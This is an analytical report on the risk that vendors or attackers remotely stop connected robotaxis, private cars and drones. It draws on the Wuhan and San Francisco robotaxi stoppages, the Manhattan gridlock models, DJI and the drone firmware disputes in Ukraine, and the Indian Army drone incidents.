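Police in Wuhan began receiving calls at 8:57 pm about Apollo Go cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), puts the number of stopped cars at 80 to 100, on main roads including the Second and Third Ring Roads. Most other reports give a figure of at least 100. Some cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads or on elevated sections, with traffic passing on both sides.

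Passengers' experiences varied. One waited about ten minutes, pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that nobody answered his repeated calls to customer service, and that after about half an hour an automated voice blamed a "network issue". HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓* adds that after nearly two hours the car drove itself to the side of the road, but he was afraid to get out and left only when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived after 11 pm.

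Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had run into the backs of some of the stopped cars.

The only official explanation is still a suspected system failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's publication, Jiemian News, that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the backend was more likely than a failure of the driving software. 凤凰网 states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped as a precaution. Lu's car supports this view, because it drove itself to the roadside after two hours and so had working driving software. But neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the cause by July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily金融科技日报 reported in September that Baidu still had not.

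The share of the fleet that stopped is also unclear. The Next Web puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) says about 400. A hundred stopped cars would be about a tenth of the fleet by the first count and a quarter by the second. The rest may have been parked, or the fault may have affected only part of the fleet.

The Wuhan accident is good evidence that one fault can stop many robotaxis at once where they seriously disrupt traffic, and that the cars' own safety logic does not reliably get them out of the way. If Zhu is right about the cause, a vendor could produce much the same result by switching off a server. If the cause was a faulty update or a mistaken command, the accident is evidence about a different kind of control. Outsiders cannot yet tell what the cause was.

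A deliberate stoppage could also be worse, because a hostile vendor could choose the morning rush hour and would not send staff to help clear the roads. The Baidu failure began at around nine on a Tuesday evening, and the company sent staff to help the police. The accident provides no evidence about takeover, since no car went anywhere that Baidu had not intended.

In April three Chinese agencies, including the industry ministry, responded by calling in officials from cities with robotaxis and telling local governments to review their own safety arrangements. The authorities also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add cars, start test projects or enter new cities, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They also suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan. The national review ended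 in late June, and permits gradually resumed. By 3 August passengers could again call Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

China then published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Chi (2026), in *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, reports that it sets requirements for when and how a car carries out a minimal-risk stop. A Baidu company was among the drafters. According to 凤凰网, the version that the drafters completed in June was more specific and required a car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with its own onboard system. A fleet that met this requirement would be much harder to paralyse by withdrawing support, but the requirement would do little against a vendor that sends authentic commands or rewrites the onboard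 system.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

The cause of the San Francisco stoppages is much better documented. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes a car would send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city politicians that the cars had few problems early in the blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reports that by the evening the growing number of requests was overloading remote assistance. Cars waited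 for answers, some in intersections and traffic lanes.

This could easily happen. If one in twelve of the 829 cars had requested help at the same moment, they would have occupied about 70 agents, roughly the number Waymo had on duty two months later for all its cities combined.

City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes during the December power outage, or about two for each car in the area (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes. In its own filing, San Francisco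 listed three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but conceded that its records could not give a comprehensive view.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Before Waymo explained what happened, Smith said the cars might have lost their connection or refused the agents' advice, or the company might have mishandled a long queue of requests. Waymo's account fits the last explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, so lost connections may have contributed too.

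The events in San Francisco show that remote assistance is a bottleneck, because unanswered requests were enough to leave cars standing in the road. A vendor could cause this kind of trouble without changing the cars' software or sending a command. Even though the company was trying to help, had its own staff in the city and kept its managers in contact with officials throughout, clearing the streets still depended partly on police and firefighters. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained that these responders were becoming "default roadside assistance".

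But the blackout caused both the requests and much of the congestion, so the figures can't be used to work out how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. They also don't reflect an ordinary day, when the traffic lights work and cars would request help less often. A fleet that lost its agents on such a day would presumably stop one car at a time. How quickly depends on how often the cars need help, which all seven companies withheld from Markey. Waymo has since updated its fleet with information about power cuts so that the cars cross dark intersections more decisively.

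### Chinese fleets abroad

Chinese companies operate robotaxis in the Gulf and are now expanding in Europe. Baidu's Apollo Go runs a fully driverless service in Abu Dhabi with a local partner, AutoGo. In Dubai, it obtained the first permit for fully driverless testing and began offering rides through the Uber app in early 2026, The Next Web reports. The service operates in 28 cities worldwide, most of them in China, according to Baidu's results for the second quarter of 2026.

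In Europe most projects are at an earlier stage. Apollo Go began road tests with the Swiss bus company PostBus in June 2026. According to FintecDaily金融科技日报, it started tests in London in late July with Uber and Freenow, a taxi app owned by Uber's American rival Lyft, and plans to carry the public there in 2027. Its Chinese competitors are also expanding in Europe. Pony.ai announced plans in October 2026 for London and then Manchester with Uber and Verne, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). WeRide said in August that it would enter Denmark, its sixth European country. Momenta has a permit to test at Level 4 across Germany.

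The companies announce cities and partners more readily than vehicle numbers. Lyft said its London tests would start with 50 cars. The Next Web gives no figure for the Gulf fleets, so it is hard to say how much disruption they could cause today. Goldman Sachs Research, cited by Global Times, put the world's commercial robotaxi fleet at roughly 7,000 in 2025 and expects about a million by 2030. Fifty cars could embarrass a government and block a few junctions. The number needed to block a whole city depends on where the cars stop.

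It is also hard to establish who controls these cars. In the British partnership, Pony.ai supplies the driving technology, Verne manages the fleet and Uber brings the passengers. That division does not show who runs the servers that can order the cars to stop, where those servers are, or who employs the people who answer the cars' requests. Those people can work outside the country where the cars drive. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), although none of the other six companies Markey questioned uses staff overseas.

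A local partner such as Verne could reduce the risk if it ran the dispatch servers and employed the support agents, because a Chinese government order to Pony.ai would then not be enough to withdraw support or send the fleet to a bridge. Pony.ai would presumably still write and sign the driving software. A partner that only charges, cleans and parks the cars could tow them away after an attack but could not prevent one.

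## How many stopped vehicles it takes to block a city

Fifty driverless taxis can jam a few junctions. Private cars are far more numerous, and a vendor that stopped all of its cars at once might close whole districts without choosing where they stopped. The best-known figures, including the claim that stalling 20% of cars would freeze Manhattan, come from *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019). In it, physicists at Georgia Tech and Multiscale Systems, a Massachusetts company, used a model to calculate how many cars would have to stop to cut Manhattan's streets into disconnected pieces.

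### Cars that happen to line up

One stopped car on a two-lane road slows traffic, but drivers can go round it. Two stopped cars, one in each lane, close the road if they are too nearly level for another car to weave between them. Physicists call this a percolation problem, a term from the study of fluids in porous materials. Water stops flowing through a rock when no open path runs all the way through. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison for disabled self-driving cars on a straight highway.

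An ordinary jam grows as more traffic arrives behind an obstacle. Percolation closes a road at once, however few cars are using it.

In the 2019 study, the researchers simulated a three-lane road, let the cars drive for 100 seconds and then stopped a random selection of them. Traffic ceased entirely in about 85% of the runs. Thomas's *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*, a summary from the American Physical Society, gives the figure as 15%, which is the share of runs in which some traffic kept moving. Neither figure is a real-world probability, because the runs ranged up to stopping every car on the road. More usefully, the study found that the outcome depended on the number of stopped cars per kilometre of lane, and hardly at all on how many others were still driving.

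That allowed the researchers to replace the simulation with a formula:

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(n−1) · (2 − s/L)^(n−1)]^((L·d)^n)

P is the probability that stopped cars block the road somewhere along its length. The road has n lanes and length L, and d is the number of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane. The distance s is 14 metres, twice the 7 metres that a car takes up in dense traffic. A third car cannot get between two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes if their centres are less than s apart.

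On one kilometre of two-lane road with six stopped cars in each lane, there are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a car in one lane with a car in the other. Each pair has a probability of 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8%, of being close enough together to block the road. The probability that none of the 36 pairs blocks it is 0.972³⁶, or about 36%, so the road has a 64% chance of being blocked.

A three-lane road has 216 possible groups of three cars, but a group blocks the road only if two such coincidences occur at once, which has a probability of about 0.077%. The chance of closure falls to about 15%, even though the road has 18 stopped cars instead of 12. One stopped car is enough to close a single-lane road.

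The formula closely matched the simulations. It also matched recordings of American highway traffic when the researchers picked vehicles at random and treated them as stopped. The model is therefore fairly solid for a single road.

### The Manhattan thresholds

Vivek and colleagues then took a street map of Manhattan, calculated each street's chance of closure from its length and number of lanes, and closed streets at random according to those chances. Up to about 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, only small pieces broke away from the network. At about 13, no large connected network of open roads remained. At about 20, almost every road was closed.

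Access to hospitals and fire stations followed the same pattern. Below 10 stopped cars per kilometre per lane, people could reach nearly all of these buildings from anywhere in Manhattan. Access fell steeply once the street network fragmented, and at a density of about 30, people could reach a hospital only from the intersection where it stood.

The busier the road, the smaller the share of traffic a given number of stopped cars represents. Thirteen stopped cars in one kilometre of a lane are 20% of the traffic when that kilometre holds 65 cars, but 10% when it holds 130, which is close to bumper to bumper.

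| Cars per km per lane | Share that must stop for fragmentation (13) | Share that must stop to close almost all roads (20) |
|---|---|---|
| 43 (midday) | 30% | 47% |
| 65 | 20% | 31% |
| 100 | 13% | 20% |
| 130 | 10% | 15% |

The popular figures come from a 2019 Georgia Tech press release, *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities*, in which Yanni said that stalling 20% of cars at rush hour would mean a "total traffic freeze". The 20% figure seems to refer to the higher threshold, at about 100 cars per kilometre per lane. According to the release, stalling 10% at rush hour would be enough to stop emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

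Silverberg, one of the study's leaders, conceded to Thomas that stopping 30% of midday traffic would be hard, but noted that a few manufacturers make many of the city's cars. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for about 10% of vehicles registered in New York State. In the model, stopping every car made by one of them at rush hour had a better than 40% chance of fragmenting Manhattan, and stopping every car made by two of them raised the chance above 95%.

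### How many cars a Chinese order could reach

*Chinesische Automarken verdoppeln Europa-Absatz* (2026) reports that Chinese brands sold 1.26 million cars in Europe in the first ten months of 2026, or 10.8% of the market. Their monthly share reached a record 14.5% in September, according to The Business Times' *Chinese carmakers double sales in Europe on hybrid demand* (2026). Lois (2026), in *El coche chino ya se lleva casi el 18 %*, puts their share in Spain at almost 18%.

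But traffic consists mostly of cars that people bought years ago. S&P Global Mobility (2026) counted about 6 million Chinese vehicles among 438 million on Europe's roads in 2025, or 1.4%. Its definition of Europe must be broad, because the yearly market shares in Inovev's *Chinese carmakers held 8% of the European market* (2026) suggest that Chinese carmakers sold only about 2 million cars from 2020 to 2025, if the market was around 13 million cars a year.

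Britain had just over 412,000 Chinese cars on the road at the end of May, according to a count cited in Bodyshop Magazine's *Chinese cars flood UK market with 412,000 sales* (2026). That is 1.1% of the 36.7 million cars reported in Alliance News' *UK vehicle fleet hits new record in 2025* (2026). The count is probably too low. It includes 206,000 MGs, but *Chinese brands take 10% car market share in 2025* reports that MG sold 85,155 cars in 2025, up 4% from the year before. That implies sales of about 167,000 in two years, which leaves an implausibly low 39,000 or so for all other years. Even if the true number were double the count, the share would be only 2.2%.

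Norway has had Chinese cars in larger numbers for longer. *Bilkvartalet 1.kvartal 2026 del 1* (2026), from the country's road traffic information council, OFV, gives their share of new car sales for every year since 2019. Xinhua's *Chinese car brands expand foothold in Norwegian market* (2026) reports that 24,524 were sold in 2025, a record year for the whole market. If total car sales in every year from 2020 to 2023 had matched that record, Norwegians would have bought about 90,000 Chinese cars by March 2026. That puts the upper limit at about 3% of the country's 2.9 million cars.

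| | Chinese share of new cars | Chinese share of cars on the road | Stopped cars per km per lane in traffic of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, broadly defined | 5.8% (2025) | 1.4% (2025) | 1.4 |
| Britain | 15% (first quarter of 2026) | 1.1% (May 2026) | 1.1 |
| Norway | 14.9% (first quarter of 2026) | at most about 3% (March 2026) | 3 |

The British sales share comes from Schmidt Automotive Research (2026). The numbers in the last column are far below 13, even on the assumption that every Chinese car in moving traffic stops at once. Stopping them all would require orders to several competing companies and a working command for every model.

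They could be somewhat higher in practice, because new cars tend to be driven farther than old ones. If Chinese cars' share of Norway's moving traffic were twice their share of its registered cars, there would be six stopped cars per kilometre per lane at rush hour. At that density, which is the one in the worked example, a kilometre of two-lane road has a 64% chance of closure. Norway would be well short of fragmentation by the Manhattan standard, but traffic would be severely disrupted.

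A count of Chinese brands also leaves out Volvo, which belongs to the Chinese group Geely and took 9% of Norwegian sales in early 2026, on top of the 14.9%. Some carmakers outside China buy the communication modules that connect their cars to the mobile network from Chinese suppliers such as Quectel. If those modules were in another 17% of Norway's cars, the exposed share would be 20%, enough for fragmentation when traffic reaches 65 cars per kilometre per lane. It is uncertain how many cars contain them, and a module supplier has less power than a carmaker. The supplier could probably cut a car's connection, but to stop the car it would still have to get a message past the gateway or obtain the carmaker's signing key.

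Exposure is also growing. In March 2026, S&P Global Mobility forecast that by 2035, 28 million of the 486 million vehicles in Europe, or 5.8%, would be Chinese. It expected that Chinese brands would not reach 15.5% of sales until 2035, but they came close to that in September 2026, at least in the narrower European market. If they held 15% of sales until all of today's cars had been replaced, they would make up 15% of the cars on the road, above the threshold for fragmentation at rush hour.

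For now, an intruder who broke into the servers of a popular non-Chinese brand could do more damage than a Chinese government order to Chinese carmakers. The most common brand in Norway makes up nearly 13% of the country's cars, about four times the share of all Chinese brands combined.

### Queues that spread

The Manhattan calculation covers only the moment after the cars stop. In the Georgia Tech release, Yunker, another of the study's leaders, said that traffic from closed roads would spill into other streets, and that including this would lower the number of cars an attacker needed. The following year, the group (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues) simulated a grid of one-lane roads in *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles* and found that even a low share of stopped cars caused serious gridlock if they stayed in place long enough.

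Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, extended this to Boston with the equation

dN/dt = r · P(N) · (1 − (N/K)²)

Here N is the number of vehicles stuck in the jam, r is the rate at which new trips begin, P(N) is the share of those trips whose route the jam already blocks, and K is the number of vehicles that fit on the city's roads. As the jam grows, it blocks more routes and traps new traffic faster. In rush-hour conditions, stopped vehicles filled half of Boston within two to four hours. The location of the first closures mattered more than their number, because many trips pass through the same few places.

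That result weakens the Manhattan model's assumption of random placement. *Gridlock Models with the IBM Mega Traffic Simulator* (2024) finds a similar pattern in ordinary city traffic, where gridlock starts at a few intersections while most roads stay relatively free. In *When Hackers Target Road Infrastructure*, Robinson (2023) reports an estimate for Washington by Vivek and Charles Harry, a colleague at the University of Maryland, that disabled vehicles would have to jam 14% of intersections to make half of all routes inaccessible.

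Random placement is still a reasonable assumption for private cars, since their owners decide where they go, but it is a poor one for robotaxis, because a vendor can send them where it chooses.

The Manhattan model also underestimates the effect of intersections. Vivek and colleagues left them out after estimating that stopped cars would close only about one in the whole borough. Their estimate used a one-kilometre road, which was almost certain to be closed already at the density they chose, so an intersection at its end barely changed the chance of closure. For a 100-metre block, closer in length to Manhattan's shorter blocks, the same calculation gives each intersection about a 6% chance of being closed, or several hundred closed intersections across the borough.

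All this suggests that the threshold of 13 is too high. But the Boston equation exaggerates the jam, because nothing in it can make N fall. It leaves out drivers turning round, people staying at home when they hear the news, and anyone clearing the roads. Two to four hours is therefore better read as the time a jam would take to develop if nobody responded to it.

Nobody has been able to check these predictions against a real event. New York's records show at most about 30 simultaneous accidents, and the robotaxi stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco also involved far too few cars.

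### Clearing the roads

The Manhattan model does not include tow trucks or people pushing stopped cars to the kerb. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) uses an average duration of 34.5 minutes for ordinary incidents that block lanes. This figure is a simulation setting, not a measurement of a mass stoppage, but it allows a rough estimate.

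Suppose a city has 1,000 kilometres of traffic lanes and 100 recovery crews, each of which takes 34.5 minutes per car. At 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, the crews would have to remove 13,000 cars, which would take about 75 hours of working around the clock. At three cars per kilometre, Norway's upper limit, they would need about 17 hours. They would work more slowly than usual if they had to get through the jam to reach the cars.

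But traffic could move again before every car was removed. On the two-lane road in the worked example, each of the 36 pairs with one car in each lane has a 2.8% chance of closing the road, so on average about one pair does. Moving one or two of the 12 stopped cars would usually open a lane. If the cars still rolled, their drivers and a few passers-by could push them aside in minutes and clear much of the blockage before the first tow truck arrived. Cars with a locked electronic parking brake would be harder to move, and a driverless car may have nobody inside to help.

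If a hostile update ruined the cars' software and each one had to go to a workshop, getting them working again could take far longer than clearing the roads. Even if British workshops could repair 5,000 cars a day, the 412,000 Chinese cars in the count would take nearly 12 weeks.

The model also leaves out parked cars. Cars parked along the kerb narrow the street, which makes it easier to block and leaves less room to push a stopped car aside. But most cars are parked at any given time, and a command that only prevents cars from starting would leave them in driveways and car parks, where they obstruct nobody. Carmakers' existing commands mostly work this way. To produce the jam in the model, a vendor would need a way to stop moving cars.

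### Delay below the threshold

Ambulances would have trouble getting through long before a city fragmented. Vivek and colleagues estimate that disruptive jams start at about five stopped cars per kilometre per lane. In one run, 2,500 stopped cars left more than 95% of Manhattan's streets open but happened to close over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. A fire station there would have been nearly useless to the rest of the city, which would not have been apparent from the citywide average. According to Robinson, an attack in Washington well below the level that cuts off routes could turn an hour's rush-hour commute into several hours.

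A single closure anywhere on its route can hold up a military convoy. With one stopped car per kilometre per lane, a kilometre of two-lane carriageway has about a 3% chance of being closed, but a 20-kilometre stretch has a 43% chance of being closed somewhere. A third lane reduces the chance for the 20-kilometre stretch to under 2%. Norway's upper limit of 3% would produce roughly this density of stopped cars on a busy motorway carrying 30 cars per kilometre in each lane.

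At 34.5 minutes per closure, the average wait on the two-lane stretch would be about 20 minutes, plus the time to get through the queue. A convoy can also bring its own recovery vehicles or use the hard shoulder. Such a delay would hardly affect a deployment planned over several days, but it could matter to a unit that had to reach a bridge or a port within the hour.

Parked cars that fail to start could also delay a mobilisation, because reservists, nurses and train drivers need to get to work. Chinese cars make up 1% to 3% of the total, so most hospitals and army units could probably cope with the absences. The loss would be more serious for an employer that had bought its whole fleet from one vendor, as bus companies often do.

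## Drones: command links, firmware and foreign parts

A vendor can stop a private car remotely because the car is nearly always on a mobile network, but a drone at the front often isn't on one. Its pilot may keep it off the internet, and the enemy jams its radio and satellite signals. Some drones need no radio link because they trail an optical fibre, a thin glass thread that carries the commands and the video.

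The table shows which routes into a drone already in service still work under these conditions.

| Route | Kept off the internet | Jammed | Guided by optical fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor account | Only if the drone needs a new login | Not in flight | Only if the drone needs a new login |
| Geofencing | Only zones already stored | Unreliable without a satellite position | Only zones already stored |
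| Firmware update | No | Not in flight | Only if the ground station is online |
| Radio link | Yes, from a transmitter nearby | Mostly no | No |
| False satellite signals | Yes, if it navigates by satellite | Only if satellite signals get through | Only if it navigates by satellite |
| Function hidden in a part | Yes, if it needs no outside message | Yes, if it needs no outside message | Yes, if it needs no outside message |

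### Accounts, fences and updates

An account requirement causes the most trouble before a drone reaches the front. DJI (2024) warns in a manual that the aircraft will fly no higher than 30 metres and no farther than 50 metres if the pilot isn't connected to the flight app or logged in. A scout drone is nearly useless at that range. But according to DJI's guidance for app developers, a login lasts until the user logs out, so the pilot can log in at home. These limits are more likely to be a problem with a new drone, or after an accidental logout where there is no connection.

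Notebookcheck reports that since June 2025, only the person whose account is linked to a DJI drone can unlink it. This is a further weakness for armies that get drones through volunteers and middlemen, because a soldier may depend on the account of a stranger who bought the drone in another country.

In 2017 DJI geofenced most of Iraq and Syria to stop fighters from using its drones to drop explosives, according to TweakTown's *Ukraine wants DJI to ground its drones used by Russia*. A geofence is map data, so it affects only a drone that has the current map and knows its own position. In January 2025 DJI replaced the blocks in its apps with warnings that the pilot can ignore, according to hi-tech.ua's *DJI no longer restricts drone flights near airports and military bases*. DJI could presumably restore the blocks with an update.

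An offline drone doesn't receive updates, but in a long war new software also arrives with each new drone. Warsaw's Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW, 2025) reports that a Ukrainian brigade each month uses several hundred FPV drones, small aircraft that the pilot flies through a live video feed. OSW expected Ukraine to make more than 4.5 million drones of all kinds in 2025, or over 12,000 a day. An army that uses up drones this quickly probably replaces much of its stock within months, and keeping the old drones offline doesn't protect it from anything a supplier has put in the new ones.

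According to The Pioneer's *SC orders Ideaforge directors to appear in drone hacking trial*, police allege that the Indian manufacturer ideaForge hacked and disabled 15 drones it had supplied to a customer in order to damage that customer's business. The company tried to have the case quashed, and India's Supreme Court ordered its directors to appear before the trial court. If the allegation is true, a vendor used its access to the drones in an ordinary business dispute, without any order from a government.

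### AeroScope in Ukraine

DJI's drones broadcast their own position and their pilot's while they fly. The company sold a receiver for these broadcasts, AeroScope, to customers who protect restricted airspace. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's government came to believe that Russian troops were using AeroScope to find drone pilots and shell them. A spokesman for a Ukrainian air-intelligence unit said in C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022) that the Russians could locate the unit's pilots and begin targeting them within five or six minutes. The number of pilots killed or injured this way is unclear.

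In March 2022 Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian deputy prime minister, published a letter to DJI's founder asking the company to switch on AeroScope for Ukrainian users and to block all DJI products in Ukraine that had been activated in other countries. In effect, he was asking a Chinese vendor to use its remote control over drones to help Ukraine. He also wrote that DJI products had been switched off in earlier conflicts, "for instance, war in Georgia". The letter gives no evidence for this, and Georgia's 2008 war with Russia was more than four years before DJI launched the Phantom, its first mass-market drone.

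DJI replied that it could not identify users' locations and that the broadcast "cannot be turned off", according to DroneDJ's *What DJI said in response to Ukraine’s request to block Russians* (2022). It offered to geofence the whole of Ukraine if the government formally asked. The geofence would have affected Ukrainian drones as well as Russian ones, and DJI conceded that it would not affect a drone whose user stayed offline, so a careful Russian unit could have avoided it. A Ukrainian government report had already told the country's own pilots not to connect DJI drones to mobile or Wi-Fi networks, according to DroneXL (2022).

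Staying offline did not protect pilots from AeroScope, because the drone sends the broadcast by radio and needs no internet connection. The broadcast could also be turned off, despite DJI's claim that nobody could do so. C4ISRNET reports that researchers had quietly shown this in 2018, and in May 2022 programmers released software that let Ukrainian pilots switch it off. Bender (2022), in *DJI drone IDs are not encrypted*, notes that the broadcast was unencrypted, although DJI had said otherwise, and describes a working receiver built from low-cost radio hardware. The Russians therefore did not strictly need DJI's own product to track pilots.

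A Ukrainian officer said that around June 2022, drones began arriving with new firmware that stopped pilots from switching off the broadcast. C4ISRNET also reported that some older drones that pilots had already made safe might become visible again. DJI could therefore change how its drones behaved in the war without contacting any of them in flight. Its motive is unclear, and it did not immediately respond to C4ISRNET's questions.

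In *A cool story, buried beneath bollocks* (2022), the security writer the grugq objects to the suggestion that China and Russia had colluded. DJI developed AeroScope for Western authorities, and American rules require drones to identify themselves by radio. That is a good explanation of why the broadcast existed, and possibly of why DJI wanted to stop users from disabling it. Some Ukrainians also accused DJI of deliberately degrading AeroScope receivers on their side. DJI denied this and suggested that the units had lost power or internet access (PetaPixel, *Ukrainians Say Russia is Still Tracking Their Drones with DJI AeroScope*, 2022), which is plausible in a country under bombardment.

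A supplier can withhold new drones without having technical access to those it has already sold. On 26 April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. *Chinese drone maker DJI has suspended sales in both Ukraine and Russia* (Gordon, 2022) quotes a spokesman who said the company wanted to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. DJI's formal statement, reported by DroneXL (2022), said the company was reviewing its compliance requirements. Both armies kept getting the drones through third parties. In May 2025 President Zelenskyy said that China had stopped supplying DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while Russia still received them, according to hi-tech.ua's *China stopped selling DJI Mavic drones to Ukraine*.

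### Replacement firmware

In 2023 a group of Russian volunteers began distributing "1001", its own modified version of DJI's firmware. Shakirov explains in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that 1001 removes the tracking broadcast, the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance. It also lets a drone fly without satellite navigation, so false position signals have less effect.

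The group claimed to have modified 100,000 drones by August 2024, 200,000 by March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May 2025. Samuel Bendett, an American expert on Russian drones, called an earlier figure of 90,000 unverifiable. Shakirov finds the numbers believable because each of the more than 400 service centres that installed the firmware would have needed to modify only one or two drones a day.

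Soldiers have thus removed much of DJI's control over many drones. Shakirov writes that nobody can reverse the change once a drone has the new firmware. But 1001 is a modified version of DJI's software, so much of the original code presumably remains, and the soldiers still need DJI's hardware. If DJI had hidden a function in code that the volunteers never examined, that function could survive the modification.

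The soldiers also became dependent on the volunteers. In July 2025 unknown attackers broke into the group's servers, put a false message on the laptops that service centres used to install the firmware, and shut the system down. The group told the centres to stop using the laptops. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that the developers thought the attackers were extremely unlikely to have tampered with the firmware. Shakirov estimated that the interruption could have deprived Russia of 500 to 560 modified drones a day. Drones that already had the firmware presumably kept flying, since they did not need the servers to fly.

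Ukrainian military intelligence made a much larger claim about a February 2024 attack on a similar Russian project. It said that Russian troops had lost access to their drones, according to Kyiv Post. Shakirov says the attack only stopped users from updating their drone controllers through the project's servers. His version is easier to believe, because a drone of this kind normally takes its commands from the pilot's controller, not from a distant server.

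### Enemy transmitters

Most drones at the Ukrainian front have no vendor account. The great majority on both sides use open-source software for the flight controller and radio link, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*.

Ukrainian operators have imitated a Russian drone pilot's radio signal to cut the drone's motors in mid-air or turn it upside down. A Russian group responded by rewriting the radio software so that the signal was harder to fake and the motors kept running if the link failed. But the change also prevented pilots from switching the motors off once the drone was armed, and some people were injured.

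False satellite signals make a drone miscalculate its position. A pilot who steers by video may be able to ignore the error, but a drone on autopilot could fly to the wrong place. Janes describes a commercial Indian counter-drone system, Indrajaal Infra, that can jam a drone's radio, feed it false satellite signals, or seize control and bring it down. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* notes that researchers have demonstrated comparable attacks on civilian drones.

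None of these attacks needs the vendor's help. A vendor could make them easier by hiding a weakness in a radio module and telling a friendly army about it, but that army would still need a transmitter close enough to reach the drone. A drone controlled through an optical fibre is not open to this kind of attack, because it has no radio command link to imitate. Such drones are no longer rare. In July 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects* cited a Ukrainian official as saying that Russia was using drones, particularly fibre-optic ones, to control all roads into Pokrovsk and two other cities.

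### The Indian Army's drones

Indian officials have made one of the strongest claims that foreign parts let an enemy take over a military drone. *Chinese Threat in Indian Drones* (Sagar, 2025) reports that an Indian-made surveillance drone left its course near the Line of Control, the de facto border with Pakistan in Kashmir, and crossed to the other side. Army sources told Sagar that someone had exploited the drone's Chinese components to take control from its Indian operators. He also reports a similar hack in early 2024, when two drones failed to take off in eastern Ladakh, near the disputed border with China.

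The army publicly gave a different explanation for what is probably the same crossing. On 23 August 2024 it said a small drone on a training flight had lost control "due to a technical malfunction" and drifted into Pakistan's Nikial sector, Outlook India reported. Officials quoted by The Wire also described a technical fault. The hacking account depends on unnamed sources, although an investigation could have overturned the army's first explanation, and an army has good reasons not to announce that an enemy captured its aircraft.

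Those sources give few technical details. In Firstpost's *Indian Army's 'Make in India' drones hacked in border areas* (2025), a summary of Sagar's article, they identify neither the component nor the command that reached it. The defence ministry found that several Indian manufacturers relied heavily on Chinese parts, which shows that the parts were common but not that anyone used them to take control. Investigators may not have been able to examine the lost drone, because Pakistani troops reportedly recovered it and India had to ask for it back. Unless Pakistan returned it, the investigators had only the ground station's records and other drones of the same model.

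One official said that the hackers were "people operating across the border", meaning the Pakistani side. Chinese parts would have mattered only if China gave Pakistan a way in or Pakistani specialists found one. That is possible, since the two countries are close military partners. But a Pakistani unit with ordinary counter-drone equipment could have jammed or misdirected the drone regardless of who made its parts, or the drone could have malfunctioned. Both of these explanations require fewer assumptions, so they are more likely on the public evidence.

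The failed take-offs in Ladakh have ordinary explanations too. Many drones will not take off without a good satellite fix, which a jammer can prevent, and the cold, thin air there weakens batteries and reduces lift. Software can also ground a drone for legal reasons. DJI's *Flight Safety Notification* warns developers that an aircraft may not fly if it fails to report the pilot's location where the rules require it. Nothing suggests that the Indian drones were DJI's, but other manufacturers can build in similar checks. These two drones stayed in Indian hands, so a published examination of them could settle much more than further accounts of the crossing.

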